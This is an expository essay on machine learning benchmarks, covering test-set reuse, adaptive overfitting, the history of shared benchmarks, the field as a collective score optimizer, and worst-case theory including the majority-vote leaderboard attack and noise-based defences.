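# The machine learning field as an optimizer of benchmark scores

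## Benchmarks, test sets and what a score can fail to show

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule on which researchers compare many models. A model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. For example, given enough labelled photographs of cats and dogs, it can label new ones. Since the late 1980s the field has increasingly judged new work by benchmark scores. Laboratories try different model designs (architectures), training procedures and settings, measure the results on shared benchmarks, and build on what scores best. Together, they are searching for higher scores. Breeding cattle for milk yield is a similar search, and it works without the cattle having any goal.

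What the field gains by searching for higher scores depends on what those scores mean. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation examples, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Most potential problems start with the split of the dataset.

### Training, validating and testing one image classifier

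CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, including frogs, trucks and ships. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). He, Zhang, Ren and Sun used it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) to study very deep neural networks, which are long stacks of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights.

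Training sets the network's weights. At each step, an algorithm compares the network's guesses for some training images with the correct labels, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The size of the shift depends on the learning rate, which is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training. He and colleagues started with a rate of 0.1, divided it by ten after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000, and stopped training at 64,000.

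To choose that schedule, they split the training images again. They trained on 45,000 and kept 5,000 as a validation set, which developers use to compare versions of a model while building it. They measured the published error rates on the 10,000 test images.

The training, validation and test sets have separate uses because a set loses its value as evidence once somebody has used it to make a choice. A large network can memorise its training images, so a good score on those proves little. Validation scores have a milder version of this problem. If a developer tries twenty schedules and keeps the one with the best validation score, that schedule won partly because it was good and partly because it happened to suit those 5,000 images. The test set is meant to give a score unaffected by such choices.

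Developers should use a test set only once. If the model is final before anyone looks at the test images, and the images are a random sample, the score is an unbiased estimate of how the model does on such images in general. The typical error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of images. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, so the score will be within 0.6 points of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Now suppose the developer sees the score, alters the network, tests again and keeps the alteration if the score went up. The new network depends on the test images because they influenced the developer's design choice, even though no weight was trained on them.

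Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace the warning against reusing test data to a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who called the mistake "training on the testing data" and remarked that it often goes unnoticed until new test samples become available. In 2017, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman still told readers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Hardt and Recht show that, in the worst case, a developer who tests about as many models as there are test examples can lose any guarantee that the test score reflects performance on new data.

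### How shared benchmarks became the field's way of judging work

In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs built a scanner and recorded 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers on punch cards, which became the first shared benchmark and were distributed by post. Laboratories had until then tested their character readers on their own data, and the results did not hold up on other data. In one example from *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a method for which Woody Bledsoe and a colleague had reported 78.4% accuracy reached 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced it on their data. Bledsoe asked for the cards, trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other ten, which may be the earliest split of this kind. His error rate was about 60%. Chao Kong Chow, using the same split, reduced the error to 41.7%, and a team that included Duda and Hart later reached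 31.7%. Human readers misread 15.7% of the characters in an informal trial. Highleyman thought the data too incomplete to serve as a proper standard, and fewer than twenty copies may ever have existed.

Funders formalized this habit. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes artificial intelligence before the late 1980s as a set of rival schools with no agreed way of settling who was right. The US defence research agency DARPA gave large grants to a few leading figures, and its programme managers often could not assess what they were paying for. After the inflated promises of those years, money for speech recognition was hard to get. DARPA responded with the common task framework, in which competing teams worked on the same narrow task and a neutral body scored them. Koch and Peterson credit the programme manager Allen Sears with the idea, in 1985, and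 his colleague Charles Wayne with the first contest, in 1987. Orr and Kang name only Wayne, as does *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), which adds that no other sort of programme could have won American funding at the time.

The two entrants in the 1987 contest were a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model that the firm BBN had fitted to data. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but BBN's model won narrowly. A year later, with five more teams competing, it won clearly, a more decisive result than years of argument had produced.

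DARPA's arrangement followed the statisticians' rule. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) describes how the organisers published the training data, a development set and the scoring software at the start, and withheld the evaluation data for periodic public tests. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, presumably on the development data.

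Later benchmarks were designed less carefully. In the 1990s, researchers assembled MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from American government data. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and anyone could download both. For years it was the standard first test for a new method. Current methods classify about 99.87% of the test images correctly, and researchers consider the benchmark solved.

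In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, launched the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It published 100 million ratings and kept back about three million more. Netflix used half of the withheld ratings to score entries on a running leaderboard and the other half to choose the winner, and teams didn't see their scores on that second half until the end. Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams submitted 44,014 entries.

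ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then made benchmark results into news. Its yearly competition, held from 2010 to 2017, required programs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, 118 of them breeds of dog. In 2012 a neural network by Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton beat every rival by more than ten percentage points. Research on neural networks then grew rapidly, and most other approaches stagnated. According to Koch and Peterson, by then a paper needed a record score to be accepted at the main conferences, though the score did not guarantee acceptance, and predictive accuracy had displaced other virtues such as simplicity, efficiency and ease of explanation.

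Benchmarks for language models, which can attempt almost any task put to them in words, look rather different:

- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 school-level arithmetic problems in words, which OpenAI published in 2021.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, screened by human programmers. A model must change the project's code so that its automatic tests pass.
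- The Arena leaderboard, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. It has no fixed dataset, so it is a benchmark only in a loose sense, but companies compete for places on it all the same.

Model developers have partly stopped using the same benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 models that eleven companies and institutes released in 2025, and found 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single announcement. Benchmarks also become less useful quickly. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, judge that models had largely saturated the leading ones by mid-2026, leaving little room at the top of the scale to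 tell the models apart.

### The score, the expected score and usefulness

People who quote a benchmark result often confuse three quantities. The first is the score, the share of the benchmark's test examples that the model gets right. The second is the expected score, the share it would get right on an unlimited supply of new examples of the same kind. The third is the model's usefulness for the task the benchmark is meant to represent, such as reading forms or fixing software.

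Freiesleben and Zezulka write the first two in terms of error. For a model f and n test examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, the measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error R(f) is the average of the same ℓ over the whole population from which the test examples came. Getting from R̂ to R is ordinary statistics. It works if the test data are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from one population, and if there are enough of them. Repeated testing undermines the independence. That does not always ruin the estimate, Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, but it can widen the margin of error considerably.

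No such formula relates R to usefulness. Treating progress on ImageNet as progress in image classification assumes that the gains carry over to other collections of pictures, and that sorting pictures into those 1,000 categories is representative of image classification in general. A bigger test set doesn't support either assumption.

The two gaps can open separately. The raw digits behind MNIST came from two groups, employees of the American Census Bureau and high-school students, and the makers of MNIST mixed them. Imagine that they had used only the employees' digits, for training and testing alike, and that a school now wants a program to read what its pupils write. Four classifiers have the same test score (the figures are invented):

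| Classifier | Test set | Unlimited fresh digits from employees | Pupils' digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| B | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| C | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| D | 98% | 92% | 80% |

The developers of B tried many versions and kept the one that happened to suit these test images. This is adaptive overfitting, a gain on a test set that comes from choosing models based on their earlier scores on it and does not carry over to fresh data of the same kind. The developers of C tested once, and their 98% is sound for Census employees, but pupils write differently. C's problem is distribution shift, a difference in kind between two sets of examples, which makes its test score a poor proxy (measurable stand-in) for its accuracy on pupils' digits. D has both faults. Testing on new digits from employees would reveal B's fault but not C's.

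A benchmark can be a poor proxy even without distribution shift. The team that won the Netflix Prize reached the 10% target on ratings it had never been scored on, so there is little reason to suspect overfitting. Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms. Its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. Netflix had also begun streaming films in 2007, and what people watched, paused or abandoned soon mattered more to it than their star ratings.

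Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often cited as a warning that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) presents it as a caution against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement. The law applies to both gaps, since selection for high scores can favour models that suit the particular test examples, as well as models that are good at the test task and little else. But it doesn't predict which gap will appear first, how fast either will grow, or whether either will become large enough to matter.

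### Hardt's puzzle

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he works, Moritz Hardt accepts nearly every complaint about benchmarks and then asks why they worked. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, where popular ones drew huge numbers of downloads and evaluations. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, not counting the trial runs behind each paper. According to the textbooks, such heavy reuse should have made the scores worthless.

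Part of his case that benchmarks worked is that the field progressed while using them. This is weak evidence, and he himself calls it hindsight more than a scientific lesson. Faster chips and larger datasets might have advanced the field with any moderately sensible measure of progress.

The evidence from rankings is much better. Models that outperform others on CIFAR-10 tend to do so on ImageNet too, and the order on ImageNet largely holds on many other datasets. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as they could manage. When they trained the main architectures of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. That would be hard to explain if those designs had won merely by suiting the quirks of ImageNet's test pictures.

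A model's accuracy on one dataset is a bad guide to its accuracy on another, even a very similar one, as researchers found when they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets from new images. Hardt concludes that benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models. When a company advertises 95% accuracy, that figure is therefore less reliable than the model's ranking.

Hardt does not apply this reassurance to language models. They are trained on vast collections of web text, and whoever runs the test usually cannot know what that text included. A weaker model may score higher because its training data happened to include more material resembling the test, and in that case the ranking is wrong as well.

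## How many laboratories together search for higher scores

Researchers working on a popular benchmark repeat the same cycle thousands of times. One of them takes a design that already scores well and changes something, such as the number of layers or the learning rate. She then trains and scores the new version. If it beats the earlier scores, she publishes the design, often with its code. Otherwise, she usually drops it and tells nobody. Other researchers copy the published design and make their own changes to it.

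Nobody directs this cycle as a whole. Each researcher wants a better model or a publication, and scores across the field rise as a result.

### Training inside, choice of design outside

The cycle contains two searches, one inside the other. In the inner loop, an algorithm trains a single model. In the outer loop, people compare the scores of trained models and decide which design to keep. Let a stand for a design, meaning everything people fix before training starts: the architecture, the training data, the learning rate and the other hyperparameters. Let w stand for the weights. Then

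w*(a) = argmin over w of L(w, a)

a* = argmax over a of S(w*(a), a)

Training finds the weights that give design *a* the lowest training error *L*, and the outer loop picks the design whose trained model has the highest benchmark score *S*. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of He and colleagues, the design included the learning-rate schedule. Comparing that schedule with another requires running all 64,000 training steps again, which produces one new benchmark score.

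In practice, developers only approximate this formula. Training starts from random weights and normally stops short of the true minimum, so the same design trained twice gets slightly different scores. Developers also don't try every a. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that a pool of n candidate examples allows 2ⁿ different training sets. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that number has more than 15,000 digits, even without counting the choice of architecture. Developers therefore try a few standard options and keep the best.

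Training, the inner loop, is efficient because the algorithm can calculate, for every weight, which direction of change reduces the error. Engstrom and colleagues applied the same approach to the outer loop, the search for a better design, by calculating how the finished model's score would respond to a small change in the training data or the learning rate. With ordinary training routines, the results were often infinite and mostly useless because the score did not respond smoothly to changes in the design. After they altered the routines to make the response smoother, their method found a learning-rate schedule for CIFAR-10 that matched one from a grid search, in which developers try every combination from a short list. In a competition for selecting training data, the method improved on the baseline by twice as much as the previous leader had.

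These results suggest why people have mostly run the outer loop by trial and error. In the inner loop, a reliable signal about which changes would help takes little computation. Getting such a signal for the outer loop takes a lot, and it may be useless until somebody redesigns the training.

Many researchers can vary only part of a system's design. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) describes applied research as a search for the best points in a space of possible systems, where each point combines, among other things, a dataset and an algorithm. Its imaginary graduate student, Grace, has to use public datasets with targets that other people defined, and she shows success by comparing her new architectures with earlier methods on several benchmarks. She can therefore vary the algorithm but not the data or the definition of success.

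### One researcher, one laboratory, the whole field

When students carry out the outer loop by hand, as Grace does, researchers jokingly call it "grad student descent", after gradient descent, the standard algorithm for the inner loop. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a series of steps. A student starts from a baseline or an earlier record-holder and measures its performance. He then tries modifications without any firm hypothesis about why they should work. When one of them helps a little, he continues in that direction until he reaches a local optimum, a design that no small change improves. This is often also a publishable result, and he comes up with an explanation only after reaching it.

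Gencoglu and colleagues object mainly to that last step, which psychologists call HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Readers of the finished paper see an idea and a successful test of it, but the test came first. Gencoglu and colleagues write from inside the field and don't count how many papers arise this way. Whether the field optimizes, though, depends less on the explanation than on the procedure, which is hill climbing. Researchers make a small change, keep it if the score goes up, and repeat.

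A careful student would do all this on a validation set. Gencoglu and colleagues expect that most research in effect uses the test set instead. They infer this mostly from incentives, since researchers have little reason to publish a method that scores below the current record on the test set.

A large laboratory also selects among its own projects. *State of play of AI progress*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, describes how researchers at the leading companies notice when a new evaluation has come within reach of current techniques, then work directly on raising that score. For example, language models did very badly in the early 2020s on MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions. Once larger models made accurate mathematics feasible, the laboratories quickly worked suitable techniques into their training data. Outsiders see little of this selection because a company usually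 announces only the model it chose.

Across the field, publication selects the methods that other laboratories then copy. The most favourable account of this copying is *Data Science at the Singularity*, in which the statistician David Donoho (2023) argues that some fields have entered a period of "frictionless reproducibility", when ideas and practices spread much faster than before. He credits sharing data, sharing code and holding competitive challenges. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) agrees in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, remarking that it is much easier to move forward when anyone can repeat an analysis at the press of a button.

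Researchers commonly copy a paper's hyperparameters and code as well as its idea, and lately the trained weights too, according to *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021). Most papers that followed up the Vision Transformer, an influential image model, started from its released weights, since few groups could afford to train it again. A new model can thus inherit what an older one learned in training as well as its design, whereas animals can't inherit what their parents learned. In the notation above, w passes from one generation to the next along with a.

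Laboratories can copy methods quickly. Gencoglu and colleagues cite figures for one of the main computer vision conferences, where papers on deep neural networks made up 1% of those accepted in 2013, 14% in 2015 and 25% in 2017.

Reviewers help keep researchers on the same benchmarks. Dehghani and colleagues note that almost every researcher eventually gets a review complaining that the method was not tested on some standard dataset or did not beat the record there. They checked the papers on pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them reported results on GLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Researchers could have used other benchmarks instead, but they would have had to argue with reviewers about it.

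News of failures spreads much less well than news of successes. A well-designed search algorithm would keep a record of the points it had already tried, but the field keeps a good record only of its high scores. Gencoglu and colleagues complain that authors are reluctant to report failures and journals are reluctant to print them, so other groups waste effort on methods that somebody has already found inferior. They propose that reviewers accept or reject a paper on its hypothesis and experimental plan, before anyone has run the experiments.

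Each level of the search multiplies the number of models tried. In an invented example, 30 laboratories work on a benchmark, each has five researchers, and each researcher tries 20 settings. The best published score is then the highest from 3,000 trained models, although the researcher who reports it has seen only 20 of them.

### The field as a genetic algorithm

Grad student descent describes one person's search for a higher score. Benjamin Recht, Hardt's co-author on *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, applied the idea to the whole field in *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility* (2024), one of sixteen published responses to Donoho. Lotfi and colleagues quote him as comparing machine learning practice to a "massively parallel genetic algorithm", in which the field pursues the goals it can approach through small improvements and neglects the rest.

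A genetic algorithm is a program that imitates breeding. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, discards the weakest, and replaces them with altered copies and combinations of the best. This describes the field better than grad student descent does, because many groups work at the same time and borrow parts of each other's designs. The second half of Recht's sentence adds that researchers also choose among goals and favour those on which small improvements are possible, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm has its goal set by a programmer. Dehghani and colleagues describe the same kind of selection among benchmarks. Some attract many entries early on, while others fall out of use because they are awkward to work with or because the area already has too many.

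Recht offered this as a way of looking at the field and did not measure anything. Theodor Spiro, an independent researcher, tried to measure it in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026), which collects 935 ablations from 161 publications. In an ablation, researchers remove or alter only one part of a model and measure the model's performance again, much as biologists disable a gene to see what happens to the organism.

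In 568 of the experiments, which Spiro calls major, researchers removed a part completely. Performance got worse in 68% of these cases, stayed about the same in 19% and improved in 13%. Smaller changes, such as a different hyperparameter, were harmful in 51% of cases and neutral in 32%. In the organisms Spiro uses for comparison, only 1% to 6% of mutations are beneficial. He attributes the higher figure for AI to engineers searching on purpose, whereas mutation is blind. The shape of the distribution looks similar in both, with many small effects and a long tail of very harmful ones. Spiro concludes that this shape depends more on the space of possible designs than on the method of searching it.

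The 68% comes from ablations, which remove part of a finished design that somebody thought worth publishing, so it is not the failure rate of new ideas. If most removals hurt the score, then most of the parts that researchers kept were contributing to it, as one would expect if they keep what works. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers often run ablations to show that their new component helps. Spiro acknowledges that published ablations may over-represent successful architectures.

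His figure for beneficial changes is less reliable. Spiro collected 140 of the entries by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795. None of the hand-collected entries shows an improvement, compared with 15.3% of the extracted ones. He says this is because the hand-collected set contains only removals, while the extracted set also includes substitutions that improved performance. But the 13% figure covers only removals. If all 140 hand-collected entries were removals, then about 17% of the extracted removals must have helped, compared with none of those collected by hand. Extraction errors could explain this gap. The choice of papers could also explain it, because Spiro took the hand-collected set from landmark publications, whose designs may contain fewer useless parts.

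For the biological half of the comparison, Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only one virus and one bacterial gene. He generated artificial samples for the other organisms from published summary statistics, so the close match he finds with fruit flies is with artificial data. This affects the comparisons of shape but not the percentages of harmful and beneficial mutations.

Spiro raises the objection that any system built from parts might show this pattern. Removing random components from a Boeing 737 would usually do harm, and in a few cases would be catastrophic, but that would not show that the aeroplane evolved. Faults deliberately introduced into ordinary software have similarly lopsided effects. He replies by citing other evidence. The number of new named architectures rose and then began to level off, as the number of species does after an evolutionary burst, and different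 groups invented 14 features, including attention, three to five times each. However, unlike separate biological lineages, machine learning researchers can learn from each other's papers, and Spiro accepts that his counts of independent inventions are upper limits.

His data modestly support the claim that researchers keep what raises the score, but give very little support to the idea that the field resembles biological evolution more closely than any other kind of engineering does.

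### Whether this counts as optimization

Engstrom and colleagues write that any procedure for choosing a training setup, grid search included, "is just an optimization algorithm". This is true by definition, so it isn't very informative, and even choosing designs by coin toss would count. It also assumes a fixed measure to maximise. A developer tuning for CIFAR-10 has such a measure, but nobody sets one for the whole field.

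To raise a score, selection needs variation among designs, a common measure, and a way for winners to persist and become the starting point for further variation. The machine learning field has all three, because researchers produce many variants, reviewers insist on the standard benchmarks, and shared code and weights preserve the winners. Scores can therefore rise across the field without any participant intending it.

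Some evidence suggests that scoring candidates and keeping the best can matter more than guiding the search cleverly. Gencoglu and colleagues cite two tests of automated architecture search, in which a program proposes the designs. In one, leading search methods did no better than random choice. In the other, random search was competitive on an image task and a language task, provided it stopped unpromising runs early. But people had decided beforehand which designs the programs could choose from, so the searches still relied on a good deal of human judgement.

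That judgement mainly affects which designs researchers try. They read theory, form ideas about why a network fails, and borrow solutions from elsewhere. The attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, came from work on translation, a problem that computational linguists had studied for decades. Random changes to an image classifier would be unlikely to have produced it. If benchmark scores determine which of the designs they try survive, the process is still selection, with better candidates. One objection to calling the field an optimizer is that judgement guides its search, but gradient descent is also guided, by the slope of the loss, and it is still optimization.

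The objection is stronger when insight, as well as scores, decides which work survives. Lotfi and colleagues give an example from 2014, when the inventors of generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, stated that they were not claiming their samples were better than those of existing methods. One reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited in the field. Cases like this show that work can survive without a record score, but not that it often does.

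A company choosing which model to release also considers what the model costs to run and whether customers will pay for it. Lotfi and colleagues argue that investors and large technology firms favour commercially viable, short-term work. Netflix never used the system that won its own prize, an extreme case of a firm selecting on something other than the score. If S included cost and revenue, the process could again be called optimization, but S would no longer be a benchmark score. At the level of a single company, this objection seems right to me, because the benchmark is one influence among several and outsiders cannot tell how much it matters.

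### An objective that keeps moving

Optimizing benchmark scores leads in no particular direction if the benchmarks keep changing. Baack and colleagues gathered data on model releases in 2025 and found that 71.9% of the benchmarks had appeared within the last three years. The most popular, based on the 2025 round of an American mathematics competition, featured in 46.8% of the releases, the tenth most popular in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. During the year, developers highlighted tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often, and tests of agents, which plan and use software tools, more often.

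Developers who use the same benchmark may not agree on what it measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but developers presented it as one in only 53.7% of the releases that featured it. In others, they listed it under reasoning or agents. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in these announcements serve market positioning more than scientific comparison.

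The study covers one year, so it can't show whether the turnover is faster than it used to be. It also covers only what companies chose to advertise. A laboratory might well train towards the same private tests for years while changing the ones in its press releases, in which case its objective would be steadier than it looks from outside.

A change of benchmark matters more if it changes which model wins. SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, averages a model's scores on eight language tasks. Dehghani and colleagues used existing results for about 55 models to calculate which would have won if SuperGLUE had contained only four of those tasks. The 70 possible sets of four produced six different winners, and the rankings from almost 60 of the sets disagreed about the order of the top three.

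They found similar instability elsewhere. On Long Range Arena, a test of eleven models designed to handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks they list. For 19 image tasks and 32 models, they compared the ranking on each task with the overall ranking using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was about 0.60, so a typical task agreed with the overall ranking on roughly 80% of pairs. For 46 Atari games and seven methods, the average was about 0.49, or agreement on roughly 75% of pairs.

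Dehghani and colleagues call this a lottery because, to succeed, a method must be good and also suit the tasks the community happens to have adopted. The word fits the very top of the table, where models are so close that a different selection of tasks can easily reverse their order, but it is too strong for the rest. Nearly 50 of the 55 language models never came first under any choice of four tasks, and agreement on 80% of pairs is far better than the 50% expected by chance. Hardt's evidence that rankings carry over from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet and beyond supports the same conclusion. Replacing one benchmark with another changes the direction of the field's search somewhat, but much of what researchers selected for on the old benchmark still helps on the new one.

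In the two-level formula, the developer looks for a design that wins on a fixed task. With more than 200 benchmarks in circulation, a developer can also keep the design and look for a task on which it wins. Dehghani and colleagues describe researchers on recommender systems and on reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and reward, as able to "make their own luck" in this way, because those areas lacked firm conventions about what to test on. In the data of Baack and colleagues, most benchmarks were each used by only one developer. Both such picking and honest specialisation would produce this pattern, and a record of announcements can't distinguish between them.

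The field therefore resembles an optimizer much more in some periods than in others. The comparison closely fits the years when thousands of researchers tested designs on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, but only loosely fits 2025, when developers shared few benchmarks and replaced them often. Frequent replacement also limits how many times anyone can query a given test set, a protection that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lacked.

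## How far repeated testing could mislead in the worst case

Once a developer changes a model because of its test score, the changed model is no longer independent of the test examples. Adaptive data analysis, a branch of theoretical computer science that took shape in 2014, studies how large the resulting error in test scores can become. The error depends on the number of test examples, n, the number of queries, k, and whether earlier scores influence the choice of later models. A query is one evaluation of a model on the test set whose result the developer sees.

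### Models fixed in advance

On a test with two equally common classes, a model that answers by tossing a coin has a true accuracy of 50%. If the test has n examples, the standard deviation of the model's score is 0.5/√n, or half a percentage point for n = 10,000.

Now suppose that researchers write down k models before any of them sees a score. The more models there are, the likelier it is that one of them gets a lucky score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the chance that one model's score is off by more than t at no more than 2·exp(−2t²n). For k models, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most k times as large:

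P(some score is off by more than t) ≤ 2k · exp(−2t²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives √(ln(40k)/(2n)). With 10,000 test examples, t is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. It grows slowly because the exponential falls so steeply that a slightly larger t offsets a thousandfold increase in the number of models. Theorists drop the constants and write the error as √(log k / n). Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that no method of computing leaderboard scores can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than this.

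If researchers worked this way, a test set would last almost for ever.

### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt also describe a way to climb a leaderboard without looking at a single test example. On a two-class test with 10,000 examples, a slightly stronger version of it goes as follows:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of labels, each chosen entirely by coin tosses, and note the scores.
2. Reverse every label in the lists that scored under 50%, so that a list with 49.6% becomes one with 50.4%.
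3. For each test example, take the label that most of the 1,000 lists now give it, and submit the result.

The final list scores about 60%. If each list comes from a program that tosses a coin for each example it receives, the majority vote of those programs is right on only 50% of fresh examples.

The 60% figure follows from basic statistics. Before the reversals, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points around 50%. The average absolute deviation is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4 points. After the reversals all the deviations are upward, so each vote on each test example is right with probability 0.504. Out of 1,000 votes, about 504 will be right, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 500 votes are right, which is a quarter of a standard deviation below the expected number. Under the normal distribution, the chance that the majority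 is right is therefore 60%.

A different calculation confirms this. One vote decides the outcome only when the others are tied, and about 1,000 coin tosses end in a tie 2.5% of the time. Each vote is 0.4 percentage points more likely to be right than a coin toss, so together the votes add roughly 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.025 = 10 points.

Simply picking the best of the 1,000 lists achieves far less. A coin-toss list scores at least 51.6%, or 3.2 standard deviations above the average, about once in 1,450 attempts, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 lists does so is about one half. The common approximation √(2 ln k) for the highest of k normal values gives 3.7 standard deviations, or 51.9%, which is a little too high when k is 1,000.

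The gap between the two strategies widens with the number of submissions (all figures are for 10,000 test examples):

| Random lists submitted | Score of the best list | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

When k is much smaller than n, the vote's gain is close to √(k/n) divided by π, so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles it. Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. This wastes half of the information and gives about 57% for 1,000 lists, but the gain still grows in proportion to √(k/n).

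They tested their version on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The vote did far better than chance on those 4,000 labels but no better than chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores offers little protection. Their proof holds even when scores are accurate only to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 examples, and competitions typically published five decimal places.

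### Why feedback makes such a difference

The formula for fixed models covers every submission in this attack except the last, which is the vote. The coin-toss lists could all have been written down in advance, but the vote depends on their scores.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) develops one way to repair the formula, which is to count every submission that might have resulted. The attacker uses each of the 1,000 scores only to decide whether to reverse that list. There are therefore 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible final votes, and someone could in principle have written them all down beforehand. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in place of k, the formula gives an error of at most 18.7 points, and the attack achieves about 10. Because the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, the bound now grows as √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n).

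Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that a researcher can get the same √(k/n) guarantee by splitting the n test examples into k pieces and using each piece once. With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, each piece has ten examples, so in the worst case reusing the whole test set offers no better guarantee than testing each model on its own ten examples.

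If the organiser knew that only the last submission depended on earlier scores, she would need to split the test set into only two pieces. She could score the random lists on one half and the vote on the other, where it would get about 50%. In practice, an organiser rarely knows which submissions used which scores.

### Adding noise to the scores

The attack relies on differences of about half a point between scores. An organiser can hide them by adding a random error to every score she reports. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 points, it mostly determines whether a reported score is above 50%, and the majority vote's score falls from 60% to under 52%. In *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), Hardt tested noise of this relative size against a version of the attack designed to beat the Ladder, a leaderboard that reports only clear improvements. The noise mostly neutralised the attack.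 But an error of 3 points would also hide most of the improvements researchers want to measure.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, showed that noise protects against every strategy, not only this one. They borrowed a definition from research on releasing statistics about people without exposing anyone's data. A randomised method M of answering questions about a dataset is differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible answers,

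P(M(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) ∈ O) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers. In words, exchanging one example for another hardly changes the probability of any answer, so the answers reveal little about any particular example.

Anything a person calculates from differentially private answers is differentially private too. So no matter how a researcher uses the noisy scores to design her next model, that model can depend only weakly on the particular test examples. Dwork and colleagues prove that its score on the test set will probably be close to its true accuracy. The organiser doesn't need to know how the researcher works or whether she is honest.

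With exact scores, the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to k. With noise, it grows roughly as √k, so a test set of n examples can support about n² queries instead of about n. After later improvements to the proofs, the worst-case error with noise is about k^¼/√n, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) report in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. For 10,000 examples and 1,000 queries, ignoring constants, the three rates compare like this:

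| Situation | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 2.6 points |
| Adaptive models, noisy scores | k^¼/√n | 5.6 points |
| Adaptive models, exact scores | √(k/n) | 31.6 points |

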